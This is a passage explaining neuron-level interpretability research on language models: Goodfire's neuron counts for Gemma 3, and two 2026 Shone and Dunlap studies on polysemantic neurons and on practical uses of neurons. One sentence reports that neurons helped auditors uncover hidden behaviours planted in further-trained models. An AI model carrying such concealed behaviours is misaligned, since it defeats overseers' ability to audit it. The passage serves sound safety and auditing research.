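So even with an accurate label for every neuron, a person would have to make sense of up to 286,000 neurons to explain what the largest Gemma 3 model does at one token. Many of them may be irrelevant to the person's question, and attribution could help pick out the relevant ones. The low share in Goodfire's model also depends partly on how the neurons are counted. inneratom-ai puts it at about 18 percent instead of 7.8 percent when the count includes an expert that is always on, or 12 percent when all the neurons are ranked together.

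*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, provided support from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what activates a neuron and also used the Jacobian lens to read what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist. It looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. Facts were also spread over many neurons, although these neurons generally represented related concepts.

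Shone and Dunlap's second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and SAE features performed similarly. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90 percent estimate directly, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so.
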